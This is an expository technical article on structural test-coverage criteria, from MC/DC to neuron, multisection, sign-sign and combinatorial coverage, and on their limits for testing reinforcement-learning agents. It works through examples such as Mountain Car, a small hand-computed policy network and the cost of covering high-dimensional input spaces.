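# Structural coverage and its limits in testing reinforcement-learning agents

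## Test coverage and what counts as a test of a reinforcement-learning agent

Structural coverage is the share of a system's internal elements that a set of tests exercises. In an ordinary program, the elements are statements, branches and conditions. In a neural network, they are neurons, ranges of neuron output, or combinations of active and inactive neurons. Software engineers have long used coverage to decide when they have tested a program enough. Research on coverage for neural networks goes back to 2017, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Some of that research concerns networks that control reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, but coverage has worked poorly there.

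### Coverage of ordinary programs

Take a function that decides whether a vehicle keeps its engine on. It has two true-or-false inputs, `near` (an obstacle is close) and `fast` (the vehicle is over its speed limit), and three lines:

```
force = 1
if near or fast: force = 0
return force
```

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Here one test is enough, because the program runs all three lines when `near` and `fast` are both true. But if the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`, the program would still pass that test. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software, gives an example of the opposite mistake, an `or` typed instead of an `and`, which a single test that runs every statement also misses. It cites a textbook's description of statement coverage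 as "generally considered useless".

Branch coverage requires the tests to take every transfer of control, so the `if` condition must be false in at least one test and true in another. The pair (true, false) and (false, false) meets this requirement and exposes the mistyped `and`, but it would not reveal the error if the programmer had forgotten `fast` and written `if near`, because `fast` is false in both tests.

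Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of the decision on its own. Three tests are enough here: (true, false), (false, true) and (false, false). The first and third differ only in `near`, the second and third differ only in `fast`, and the outcome changes in both cases. These tests would still miss an "exclusive or" used by mistake, because it gives the right answer on all three and is wrong only when both conditions are true, where it returns false.

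Testing every combination of inputs to a decision with *n* inputs takes 2ⁿ tests, while modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least *n* + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems from 1995. The great majority, 16,491 of them, had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. An expression with 36 inputs has about 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC needs a minimum of 37 tests. DO-178B, the guidance that aviation developers follow to get software approved, calls for MC/DC only at level A, its most demanding level.

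None of these criteria can detect missing code. Suppose the engine is also required to stop when the distance sensor fails. The function above doesn't check the sensor, but a test set can still reach full MC/DC on that function.

### Judging a test set and steering the search

An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a test set is thorough enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines it as a function *C*(*p*, *s*, *t*) of a program *p*, its specification *s* and a test set *t*. If *C* returns true or false, it is a stopping rule. If it returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of statements that ran, it is a measurement, which a tester can turn into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold.

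In this first use, coverage is a way to judge tests that already exist. Aviation engineers keep strictly to this use, treating coverage as "a measure, not a method or a test", in the words of Hayhurst and colleagues. They write their tests from the requirements, then check which code those tests did not exercise. When they find a gap, they write the missing test from the requirements rather than from the code.

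The second use is coverage guidance, in which gains in coverage decide which test to keep or run next. It is common in fuzzing, a form of automated testing that repeatedly alters earlier inputs and runs the results. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input for further changes if it increases coverage. Testers of neural networks use coverage in both ways. According to Guo and colleagues, the premise of guided search is that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. Their survey of 89 papers lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

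Evidence that coverage helps testers find faults doesn't show that it measures the quality of a finished test set, or vice versa. Choosing tests to raise coverage might find some faults quickly even if the final percentage doesn't indicate how many remain. Coverage could also track the quality of finished test sets well but be a poor guide for choosing tests, if computing it after every run takes longer than doing another dozen runs.

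### Agents, episodes and failures

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this as a loop in which, at each time step, the agent receives the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's policy is the function that picks its actions, and in deep reinforcement learning that function is a neural network. One run from an initial state to an end is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is its trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to maximize total reward.

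Mountain Car is a standard small example. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. In the version that Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page documents (Gymnasium is a widely used library of such environments), the state is two numbers: a position *x* between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity *v* between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions *a*: push left (0), do nothing (1) and push right (2). Each step updates the car by

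*v*ₜ₊₁ = *v*ₜ + 0.001(*a*ₜ − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3*x*ₜ)

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *v*ₜ₊₁

with both values clipped to their ranges. Every step costs a reward of −1. The episode ends when the car reaches position 0.5, or after 200 steps.

The engine is weaker than the slope. By these equations, a car that starts at rest at −0.5 and pushes right at every step turns back at about −0.27, nowhere near the flag. It has to rock to and fro to gather speed, and a two-line policy will do that by pushing whichever way the car is already moving:

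```
if velocity < 0: return 0
return 2
```

From −0.5 the car now swings right to about −0.27, left almost to the wall at −1.2, and then right again over the top. That one episode runs both lines and takes the `if` both ways, so statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC are all complete. If the 0 and the 2 are swapped, the car pushes against its own motion, loses speed and stays in the valley until time runs out, but coverage is again complete. Zhu and colleagues point out that, in general, a coverage score does not depend on whether the program's outputs were correct, so correctness has to be checked separately.

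A test also needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether an episode passed or failed. For Mountain Car, an obvious oracle fails any episode that uses up its 200 steps without reaching the flag. A stricter one might fail any episode longer than 150 steps, so the same run could pass under the first oracle and fail under the second. A failure is also not the same as a low reward, although the two often go together. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) points out that every successful test earns the same reward in Cart Pole, another small benchmark, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The reward therefore cannot separate a comfortable success from a narrow one.

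In conventional usage, a fault is a defect in the software and a failure is a run in which the software produces a wrong output. The distinction is harder to draw for a trained network, because the defect usually can't be traced to a line of code. Papers on testing agents often count each starting state from which the agent fails as a fault, so two nearly identical starting states that fail for the same reason count as two faults.

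### What a test is

Most studies test an agent by setting up an initial state, letting the agent run, and applying the oracle to what happened. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test case this way. Lin and colleagues add that the tester changes nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful definition of a test case. It is a pair *x* = (*s*₀, key), where *s*₀ is the starting state and the key fixes all the randomness in the simulator. Running policy π on *x* yields a trajectory τ, and the oracle maps τ to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. Mountain Car needs no key, because nothing in it is random after the start. Other environments need one, but some do not offer it. Mazouni and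 colleagues report that they know of no way to fully control the randomness in the driving simulator CARLA, so a policy may fail from a given starting state on one run and pass from the same state on another.

The definition of a test should include the policy as well as the starting configuration, because a start that made an earlier policy fail may not make a later one fail. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran 4,547 configurations from the training of a car-parking agent, this time with the finished agent. The outcome changed for 91 of them, with 71 earlier failures now passing and 20 earlier passes now failing. The failure rate, which is the probability that a randomly drawn test makes the agent fail, fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent.

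Some failures provide no information about any policy because the test is impossible to pass, for example when parked cars block every route to the agent's target slot. Betten and colleagues therefore keep a test only if at least one policy in a reference group has passed it. This check is sound, but it is conservative because it also discards possible tests that are too hard for every policy in the group.

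### Three spaces to cover

"Covering the inputs" of an agent can mean at least three things, and papers do not always separate them.

The smallest unit that can count as a test is the input the network receives at one step. In Mountain Car, this input is a position and a velocity, so the possible inputs form a rectangle. Ordinary episodes can't reach some parts of it. For example, a car at position 0.4 moving left at the maximum speed of 0.07 would have needed a run-up from beyond the flag, where the episode is already over. Ordinary episodes can therefore never cover 100 per cent of the rectangle.

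The configuration space is the set of initial states and environment settings from which a tester can start an episode. By default, Gymnasium places the car between −0.6 and −0.4 with zero velocity, which covers one ninth of the position range and a single value of velocity. A tester can widen this range, but choosing where an episode starts is still different from choosing the inputs the network receives later. Lin and colleagues state explicitly that their test case is not the input to the agent. The difference between starting states and later inputs is greater in larger tasks. In the Humanoid benchmark that Xu and colleagues use, a test sets 47 numbers describing the body's initial joint state, each within 0.03 of a reference pose, and the agent then has to stay upright for 300 steps. The starting states are all similar, but the network's input 100 steps later, in the middle of a stumble,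 may resemble none of them.

The third space consists of whole trajectories. Over 200 steps, Mountain Car allows 3²⁰⁰ sequences of actions, roughly 10⁹⁵. A fixed policy from a fixed start produces only one of them, but the tester does not know which until the episode has run. MDPFuzz, the tool that Mazouni and colleagues re-examined, computes coverage in this space from the sequence of states in each episode, without using the network's internals.

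Structural coverage is awkward to apply to a policy network because it measures how neurons respond to single-step inputs, which the tester did not pick. The tester picks a point in the configuration space, and the oracle passes or fails the whole trajectory.

### Cost, lost detail and the random baseline

The first difficulty is the time and computation that testing takes. Xu and colleagues note that a single simulator run can take tens of seconds and that the configuration spaces are too large to enumerate; the space for their parking task has 24 dimensions. At 30 seconds a run, one simulator completes 2,880 tests in a day. Measures of the network's internal activity, such as neuron coverage (the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one input), add computation because that activity must be recorded at every step.

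The other difficulty is that a coverage score leaves out behavioural detail. It records that some element was active at some point, but not the order or timing of events, so it cannot distinguish pushing with the car's motion from pushing against it. Reducing the computation needed for the score would not restore this information.

Both difficulties would matter less if coverage still helped in practice. The natural way to check is to compare it with random testing, which draws configurations independently from a fixed distribution, without feedback from earlier tests. Random testing needs no access to the network and almost no computation beyond running the tests. When the distribution matches the conditions in which people will use the agent, Zhu and colleagues call the method representative random testing, and the share of failing tests also estimates how often the agent will fail in use.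 A guided search doesn't provide that estimate, because it deliberately favors unusual configurations.

Random testing is also more effective than it sounds. At the parking agent's failure rate of 1.4 per cent, independent draws from the same configurations would produce about one failure in every 70 runs, or about 40 a day if each run takes 30 seconds. To improve on this, coverage-guided testing has to find more failures, or more varied ones, in the same total time, including the time spent measuring coverage.

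## The coverage criteria for neural networks, computed on a small policy

The code that evaluates a neural network does the same arithmetic in the same order for every input, so almost any test achieves full statement coverage. Pei, Cao and colleagues (*DeepXplore*, 2017) ran ten random tests on each of fifteen networks and reached 100 per cent line coverage every time. They proposed counting neurons instead of lines, and later papers proposed counting several other elements. The differences between these criteria are easiest to see on a network small enough to work out by hand.

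Take a policy with two inputs, a position *x* and a velocity *v*, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its hidden layer has three neurons, or units:

*h*₁ = relu(*x* + *v*)

*h*₂ = relu(*x* − *v*)

*h*₃ = relu(*v* − 0.5)

Here relu(*z*) is *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is on when its output is above 0. Later layers would turn these three numbers into an action, but most of the criteria below can do without them. The test set consists of two states, A and B:

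| State | *x* | *v* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

### Neuron coverage and its threshold

In neuron coverage the element is the single neuron. A test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a threshold *t*. For a test set *T* and a set of neurons *N*, with φ(*x*, *n*) as the output of neuron *n* on input *x*,

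NC(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : φ(*x*, *n*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where this one has "for at least one", but the paper's text makes the intended meaning clear.)

At a threshold of 0, state A covers *h*₁ and *h*₂ and state B covers *h*₁ and *h*₃, so coverage is 3/3. At 0.5, only *h*₁ is covered, so coverage is 1/3. More tests could raise that to 2/3 but no further, because *v* never exceeds 1 and so *h*₃ never exceeds 0.5. A tester can't learn from the score alone that one of the two uncovered neurons can't be covered.

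There is no standard threshold. Pei and colleagues themselves used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the same test sets at four thresholds. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Network | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (handwritten digits) | 100 | 61.9 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
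| LeNet-5 (handwritten digits) | 96.1 | 85.7 | 74.0 | 67.1 |
| ResNet20 (small photographs) | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 14.0 |
| TinyTaxiNet (runway images) | 67.7 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 52.9 |

ResNet20 has the highest coverage of the four at a threshold of 0.5 and the lowest at 0.75. In TinyTaxiNet, which estimates how far an aircraft has strayed from the centre line, about a third of the neurons stay off for all 7,386 test images. We can't tell from this figure whether the test set is too narrow or whether no runway image would turn those neurons on.

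Coverage also depends on whether outputs are rescaled. For networks whose layers have different output ranges, Pei and colleagues subtract the smallest output in a layer from each output and divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest. This turns A's outputs into (1, 0.5, 0) and B's into roughly (1, 0, 0.36). At a threshold of 0.45, coverage is 2/3 with rescaling and 1/3 without it. Rescaling also makes a neuron's score depend on the other neurons in its layer, because the layer's largest output becomes 1 however small it was.

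These choices make published figures hard to compare. For LeNet-1, on the same 10,000 test digits and at the same threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues report 57.7 per cent coverage and Usman and colleagues report 23.8 per cent. The two teams used differently trained copies of the network. They also seem to have counted different sets of neurons, since Pei's team lists 52 and the percentages from Usman's team fit a total of 42.

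### Sections and edges of a neuron's range

A neuron that reaches 0.1 and one that reaches 1.9 are both simply on at a threshold of 0. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer elements. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, low*ₙ* and high*ₙ*. In k-multisection coverage they cut that range into *k* equal sections, and each section of each neuron is an element:

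KMNC(*T*, *k*) = (number of sections that at least one test's output falls in) / (*k* · |*N*|)

Suppose the training data filled the whole input square, so that the ranges of *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are [0, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 0.5]. Dividing each range into four sections gives twelve elements. The two outputs of *h*₁, 0.8 and 1.1, fall in its second and third sections. Those of *h*₂ fall in its second and first, and those of *h*₃ in its first and fourth, so coverage is 6/12.

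No other pair of tests could have done better, because each test covers at most one section per neuron. In general, with |*T*| tests and *k* sections per neuron, the score can't exceed |*T*|/*k*. In one *DeepGauge* experiment the test set was 5,000 photographs and *k* was 10,000, so coverage couldn't exceed 50 per cent. The reported scores were 13.5 per cent for the image classifier VGG-19 and 22.8 per cent for ResNet-50.

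Outputs outside the recorded range are the elements in two further criteria. Neuron boundary coverage has two elements per neuron, an output above high*ₙ* and an output below low*ₙ*:

NBC(*T*) = (neurons driven above high*ₙ* + neurons driven below low*ₙ*) / (2 · |*N*|)

Strong neuron activation coverage counts only outputs above the range and divides by |*N*|. With the ranges above, both it and boundary coverage are always zero, because those ranges already contain every possible output. If *x* and *v* had never exceeded 0.75 in training, the ranges would shrink to [0, 1.5], [0, 0.75] and [0, 0.25], and B's value of 0.4 for *h*₃ would be above its range. Boundary coverage would then be 1/6 and strong activation coverage 1/3. The same change would lower multisection coverage from 6/12 to 4/12, even though the network and the tests are unchanged. Half of the boundary elements would still be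 impossible to cover, because a relu unit whose lowest recorded output is 0 can't go below it.

Boundary scores depend heavily on where the edges are set. For LeNet-1, Ma and colleagues report 43.3 per cent with the edges at the recorded extremes and 8.7 per cent after moving each edge outward by one standard deviation. Usman and colleagues report 0.87 per cent for their own LeNet-1, tested on the same digits with edges taken from the training set.

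An image classifier has a fixed training set, but a reinforcement-learning agent trains on whatever states its successive policies visit, including the poor early policies. A tester therefore has to decide which of those states should set the ranges.

### The most active neurons in a layer

*DeepGauge* also contains two criteria based on rank. A test covers a neuron, for top-k neuron coverage, if the neuron's output is among the *k* largest in its layer:

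TKNC(*T*, *k*) = (neurons that are in their layer's top *k* for at least one test) / |*N*|

In the example, *h*₁ has the largest output on both states, so top-1 coverage is 1/3. More tests can raise it only if they produce ties, because *x* + *v* is never smaller than *x* − *v* or *v* − 0.5. For *k* = 2, state A adds *h*₂ and state B adds *h*₃, so coverage is 3/3. For *k* = 3, any single test gives full coverage.

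By this definition, coverage can only rise as *k* grows. But Usman and colleagues report that coverage for LeNet-1 fell from 88.6 per cent at *k* = 10 to 1 per cent at *k* = 1,000, so their tool must be computing something else at the larger *k*.

The companion measure, top-k neuron patterns, records the top *k* neurons in every layer for each test and counts the distinct records. A and B give two patterns for *k* = 2 and one for *k* = 1. The count has no stated upper limit, so it can't be read as a percentage. On large networks it may reflect little more than the number of tests. In both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, even at *k* = 1.

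### Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

None of these criteria accounts for how one layer affects the next. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to do this, treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Each element to be covered is a pair of neurons, one from each layer. Covering it takes two tests, because it means showing that a change in one neuron accompanies a change in the other.

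The example needs another layer for this. The layer has one unit, *d* = relu(*h*₂ − *h*₃ + 0.1). The unit's sum (the expression inside the brackets) is 0.5 on A and −0.3 on B. The three pairs to cover are (*h*₁, *d*), (*h*₂, *d*) and (*h*₃, *d*).

A neuron can change in two ways between tests. Its sign changes if its sum goes from negative to zero or above, or back. Its value changes if it moves by an amount the tester defines as large, here a factor of two. Combining these two kinds of change gives four criteria. The examples in the table also use the states C = (0.8, 0.6), D = (0.95, 0.9) and E = (1, 0).

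| Criterion | Change in the earlier layer | Change in the later neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | One neuron changes sign and no other does | Its sign changes | B and C: *h*₂ turns on; *d*'s sum goes from −0.3 to 0.2 |
| Sign-value (SV) | One neuron changes sign and no other does | Its value changes but not its sign | C and A: *h*₃ turns off; the sum goes from 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Value-sign (VS) | One neuron's value changes and no neuron changes sign | Its sign changes | C and D: *h*₂ drops from 0.2 to 0.05; the sum goes from 0.2 to −0.25 |
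| Value-value (VV) | One neuron's value changes and no neuron changes sign | Its value changes but not its sign | A and E: *h*₂ rises from 0.4 to 1; the sum goes from 0.5 to 1.1 |

For each criterion, coverage is the number of pairs covered divided by the total number of pairs. The original test set scores zero on all four criteria because *h*₂ and *h*₃ both change sign between A and B, which every criterion rules out.

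Sign-sign coverage is meant to show that one neuron independently affects another, but it gives weaker evidence than MC/DC gives for a program. MC/DC keeps the other conditions' true or false values fixed, whereas sign-sign coverage fixes only the signs of the other neurons in the first neuron's layer. The pair (*h*₂, *d*) counts as covered by B and C because *h*₃ stays on, even though *h*₃ drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and contributes more to the change in *d*'s sum than *h*₂ does. If *h*₃ had stayed at 0.4, the sum would have been −0.1 and *d* would have remained off.

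The tester also has to choose how large a change in value must be to count. Sun and colleagues required at least a doubling of the later neuron's sum for sign-value coverage and a fivefold increase for value-value coverage, and they describe both numbers as experimental. They set no minimum for the earlier neuron, so one suitable pair of tests covers every neuron in the earlier layer.

These criteria require a lot of computation. For this reason, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left sign-sign coverage out of its main study, and Usman and colleagues replaced single neurons with groups of neurons.

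### Combinations and activation patterns

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, took their elements from combinatorial testing, which rests on the observation that most faults in ordinary software involve only a few parameters at a time. Their tool, DeepCT, records each neuron as on (1) or off (0) and considers every group of *t* neurons within a layer. A group has 2ᵗ possible on/off settings. If Θ is the set of groups, then

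dense coverage = (settings that occur in the tests, summed over all groups) / (2ᵗ · |Θ|)

sparse coverage = (groups in which all 2ᵗ settings occur) / |Θ|

For *t* = 2, the example has three groups with four settings each. State A sets the three units to (1, 1, 0) and B sets them to (1, 0, 1), so together they cover two of the four settings in each group. Dense coverage is 6/12. Sparse coverage is 0/3 because no group has all four settings covered.

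When *t* equals the size of the layer, there is just one group, and its settings are the layer's activation patterns. The example has eight patterns, and A and B cover two of them. Three of the other six, (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), can't occur, because *h*₁ is off only when *x* + *v* = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and then *h*₂ and *h*₃ are off as well. The all-off pattern is possible, but only at the single point *x* = *v* = 0, and drawing inputs at random from the square will never hit it.

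Sun and colleagues instead define pattern coverage as the share of regions of the input space that contain a test, where a region is the set of all inputs with the same pattern. They call it safety coverage and compare it to covering every path through a program. This definition excludes patterns that no input can produce, so the score becomes 2/5. It becomes 2/4 under their convention that a neuron whose sum is exactly 0 is on, because *h*₁ is then always on. Two tests on a three-unit network can therefore score 25, 40 or 50 per cent, depending on the definition of pattern coverage.

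### Criteria that are too easy or impossible to complete

The last column of this table gives the largest number of elements that any test set could cover. The boundary and strong activation rows use the narrower training range, and the pattern row uses all eight patterns as its total.

| Criterion | Elements | Covered by A and B | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
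| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Multisection, *k* = 4 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Boundary | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Strong activation | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Top-1 (ignoring ties) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sign-sign, with *d* | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two-way dense | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Two-way sparse | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation patterns | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is complete after two tests, so it can't help a tester choose a third. The stronger criteria leave room for more tests, but most of them include elements that no test can cover, so complete coverage is impossible under those criteria. A tester could exclude these elements from the total if they were known. Identifying them takes a few lines of algebra for this policy, but it is a hard computation for a policy with hundreds of neurons.

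Sun and colleagues point out that a few training inputs can complete neuron coverage and that completing safety coverage is computationally intractable. They intended their own criteria to fall between the two. They also rank criteria by strength, calling one weaker than another if every set of tests that completes the second also completes the first. In their ranking, neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, which is weaker than safety coverage. The ranking seems to assume that every element can be covered. Under their convention, four tests complete safety coverage in the example, but sign-sign coverage never exceeds 2/3 because *h*₁ never changes sign.

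Coverage under strong criteria isn't always low. The standard test sets that Usman and colleagues used reached only 5.8 to 44.2 per cent sign-sign coverage, but Sun and colleagues reached 86.7 to 100 per cent on ten small digit classifiers by using linear programming to construct tests for specific pairs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one team counted groups of neurons and the other single neurons, but they suggest that targeted tests can cover many of the pairs that other tests rarely reach.

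That technique is less useful for an agent. A linear program can set every pixel in an image of a digit, but someone testing an agent chooses only the starting state. The program may therefore find an input that would cover a missing pair but never occurs in an episode.

### Coverage over an episode

All the definitions so far apply to a set of single inputs. Measuring coverage for an agent also requires a rule for combining the inputs from the steps of an episode. *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, a preliminary 2020 study by Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, defines four measures. Let λ(*n*, *i*, *e*) be 1 if neuron *n* is active at step *i* of episode *e* and 0 otherwise. The paper doesn't state the threshold for "active", so this section uses 0.

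- Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of the network's neurons that are active at one step: Σ*ₙ* λ(*n*, *i*, *e*) / |*N*|.
- Neuron layered coverage (NLC) is the same share within one layer.
- Cumulative neuron coverage (CNC) is the share of the network's neurons that have been active at least once up to a given step and episode.
- Cumulative neuron layered coverage (CNLC) is the cumulative share within one layer.

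Suppose an agent with the small policy meets state A at one step and B at the next, and count *d* as a fourth neuron in a layer of its own:

| Step | NC | NLC, hidden layer | NLC, layer of *d* | CNC | CNLC, hidden layer | CNLC, layer of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (state A) | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/1 |
| 2 (state B) | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0/1 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 1/1 |

The term "neuron coverage" refers to different measures in different papers. Pei and colleagues' version corresponds to the cumulative measure here. Trujillo and colleagues use the term for the fraction of the network that is active at one moment, which can fall from one step to the next. This measure and its layered form are the ones they correlate with reward.

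The paper's cumulative formula also has a mistake. It sums λ over all the steps, so it counts a neuron again each time it is active, and it gives 5/4 for the two steps above. The accompanying text refers to unique neurons, so the table counts each neuron only once.

Cumulative coverage never falls, so it tends to be higher after a longer run. In Mountain Car, failed episodes last longer than successful ones, so they have more chances to activate neurons. Coverage is even harder to interpret during training because the weights keep changing. A score of 100 per cent after a thousand training episodes means that each neuron was active in some version of the policy, but the finished policy may never activate all of them.

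## What it costs to cover a high-dimensional input space

The small policy in the previous section has two inputs, so a tester could cover its input space by dividing it into cells and running one test in each. Ten intervals per input make 100 cells, which take 100 tests to cover. A third input divided the same way would raise the total to 1,000. In general, dividing each of *d* dimensions into *k* intervals makes *k*ᵈ cells. Each test falls into exactly one cell, so full coverage takes at least *k*ᵈ tests.

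How many tests a tester can afford depends on the simulator. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave random testing and five fuzzing methods 12 hours each on three benchmarks and ran everything five times. Random testing managed the following, on average:

| Benchmark | Dimensions varied | Tests in 12 hours | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
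| Mountain Car | 1 | 626,885 | 0.07 |
| BipedalWalker | 15 | 444,764 | 0.1 |
| CARLA | 63 | 2,377 | 18 |

In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, the 15 numbers include a description of the terrain. In the driving simulator CARLA, they describe the route, the weather, the initial state of the agent's car and the positions of other vehicles.

With ten intervals per dimension, BipedalWalker has 10¹⁵ cells. The 444,764 tests can reach at most about 4 in every 10 billion of them, and running one test per cell at the same speed would take about three million years. Running a thousand simulators in parallel would offset only the cells added by three of the 15 dimensions. In CARLA, even two intervals per dimension give about 9 × 10¹⁸ cells, compared with 2,377 tests.

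In BipedalWalker, coarser cells help only when each dimension is split into just two intervals. This makes 32,768 cells, far fewer than the number of tests. Three intervals make 14.3 million cells, and the same tests can reach no more than 3.1 per cent of them. The only grid that a tester can fill in 12 hours therefore has cells that each span half of every range, and a single passed test is weak evidence about the rest of such a cell.

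Narrower cells have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Kang and colleagues varied only the starting position in Mountain Car, so ten tests can cover ten intervals. Their agent fails from about 1.1 per cent of random starts. If the tester picks one random start in each interval, the ten tests produce 0.11 failures on average, so the chance of seeing any failure is at most 11 per cent despite complete coverage. Lin and colleagues found that the failures of the agents they studied formed two main patterns, solid blocks and scattered points. A scattered failure can easily lie in a cell already covered by a passing test.

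### Filling cells at random

Random testing needs more than one test per cell, because many tests land in cells that earlier tests have filled. Suppose there are *N* equally likely cells and *j* of them are still empty. The next test lands in an empty cell with probability *j*/*N*, so filling one more cell takes *N*/*j* tests on average. Adding this up from *j* = *N* down to *j* = 1 gives

expected tests = *N*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) ≈ *N*(ln *N* + 0.58)

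Covering every cell with random tests is the coupon-collector problem, named after someone trying to complete a set of coupons by buying packets at random. If all cells are equally likely, covering 100 cells takes about 519 tests on average, including 100 for the last cell alone. Covering BipedalWalker's 32,768 coarse cells takes about 360,000 tests, which just fits into the 12 hours. Covering 10¹⁵ cells takes 3.5 × 10¹⁶ tests, or 35 times the minimum of one test per cell. Unequal probabilities raise these averages, since a single cell with probability *p* takes 1/*p* tests on average to hit.

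Accepting incomplete coverage removes most of this overhead. After *m* random tests, about 1 − e^(−*m*/*N*) of the cells are covered, so 90 per cent coverage takes 2.3*N* tests. For BipedalWalker's fine grid, this cuts the number of tests by a factor of 15, from 3.5 × 10¹⁶ to about 2.3 × 10¹⁵.

A tester who chooses the starting configurations can avoid the overhead by placing one test in each cell. That isn't possible for the inputs the network receives later in an episode, because the tester doesn't choose them.

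Those later inputs can also have far more dimensions than the configuration. If the agent sees through a camera, each pixel is a dimension. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 dimensions, and with two values per pixel, there are about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible images. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, write that covering combinations of pixels is infeasible at this size and that a single pixel is too small to carry any meaning.

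### Pairs and triples instead of cells

Perhaps nobody needs to fill every cell, if most faults depend on only a few variables. The combinatorial testing that DeepCT applied to neurons also works on inputs, where it leads to *t*-way coverage, the share of value combinations of every *t* variables that appear in at least one test. A covering array is a set of tests that brings this share to 100 per cent. Here is one for pairs of three yes-or-no settings:

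| Test | Rain | Night | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Each test covers three pairs at once, so four tests cover every pair of values, whereas testing every full combination would take eight. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. For *d* variables with *k* intervals each, there are (*d* choose *t*) · *k*ᵗ combinations of *t* variables' intervals to cover. Each test covers (*d* choose *t*) of them, so at least *k*ᵗ tests are needed, however large *d* is.

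The minimum isn't always achievable, but a short argument gives a number that is always enough. With ten intervals, a random test contains a given *t*-way combination with probability 1/10ᵗ. If there are *M* combinations, *n* random tests miss *M*(1 − 1/10ᵗ)ⁿ of them on average. Once that average is below 1, at least one set of *n* tests must miss none. For CARLA's 63 dimensions with ten equally likely intervals each, the figures are:

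| *t* | Combinations | Tests: at least | Tests: always enough | Share covered by 2,377 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195,300 | 100 | about 1,200 | practically 100% |
| 3 | 39.7 million | 1,000 | about 17,500 | 91% |
| 4 | 6.0 billion | 10,000 | about 225,000 | 21% |
| 6 | 68 trillion | 1 million | about 32 million | 0.2% |

So the reply works for pairs and perhaps, with a good covering array, for triples, but not for six-way combinations. A million tests would take about 420 of Kang's 12-hour CARLA campaigns, or 210 days of continuous simulation, and the true minimum number of tests may be several times higher.

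As the last column shows, an ordinary random campaign already covers practically every pair. Pairwise coverage is therefore a poor adequacy criterion for such a campaign, because the score would be about 100 per cent whether or not the tester had considered combinations. It could be useful for much smaller test sets, where a covering array can eliminate most of the runs.

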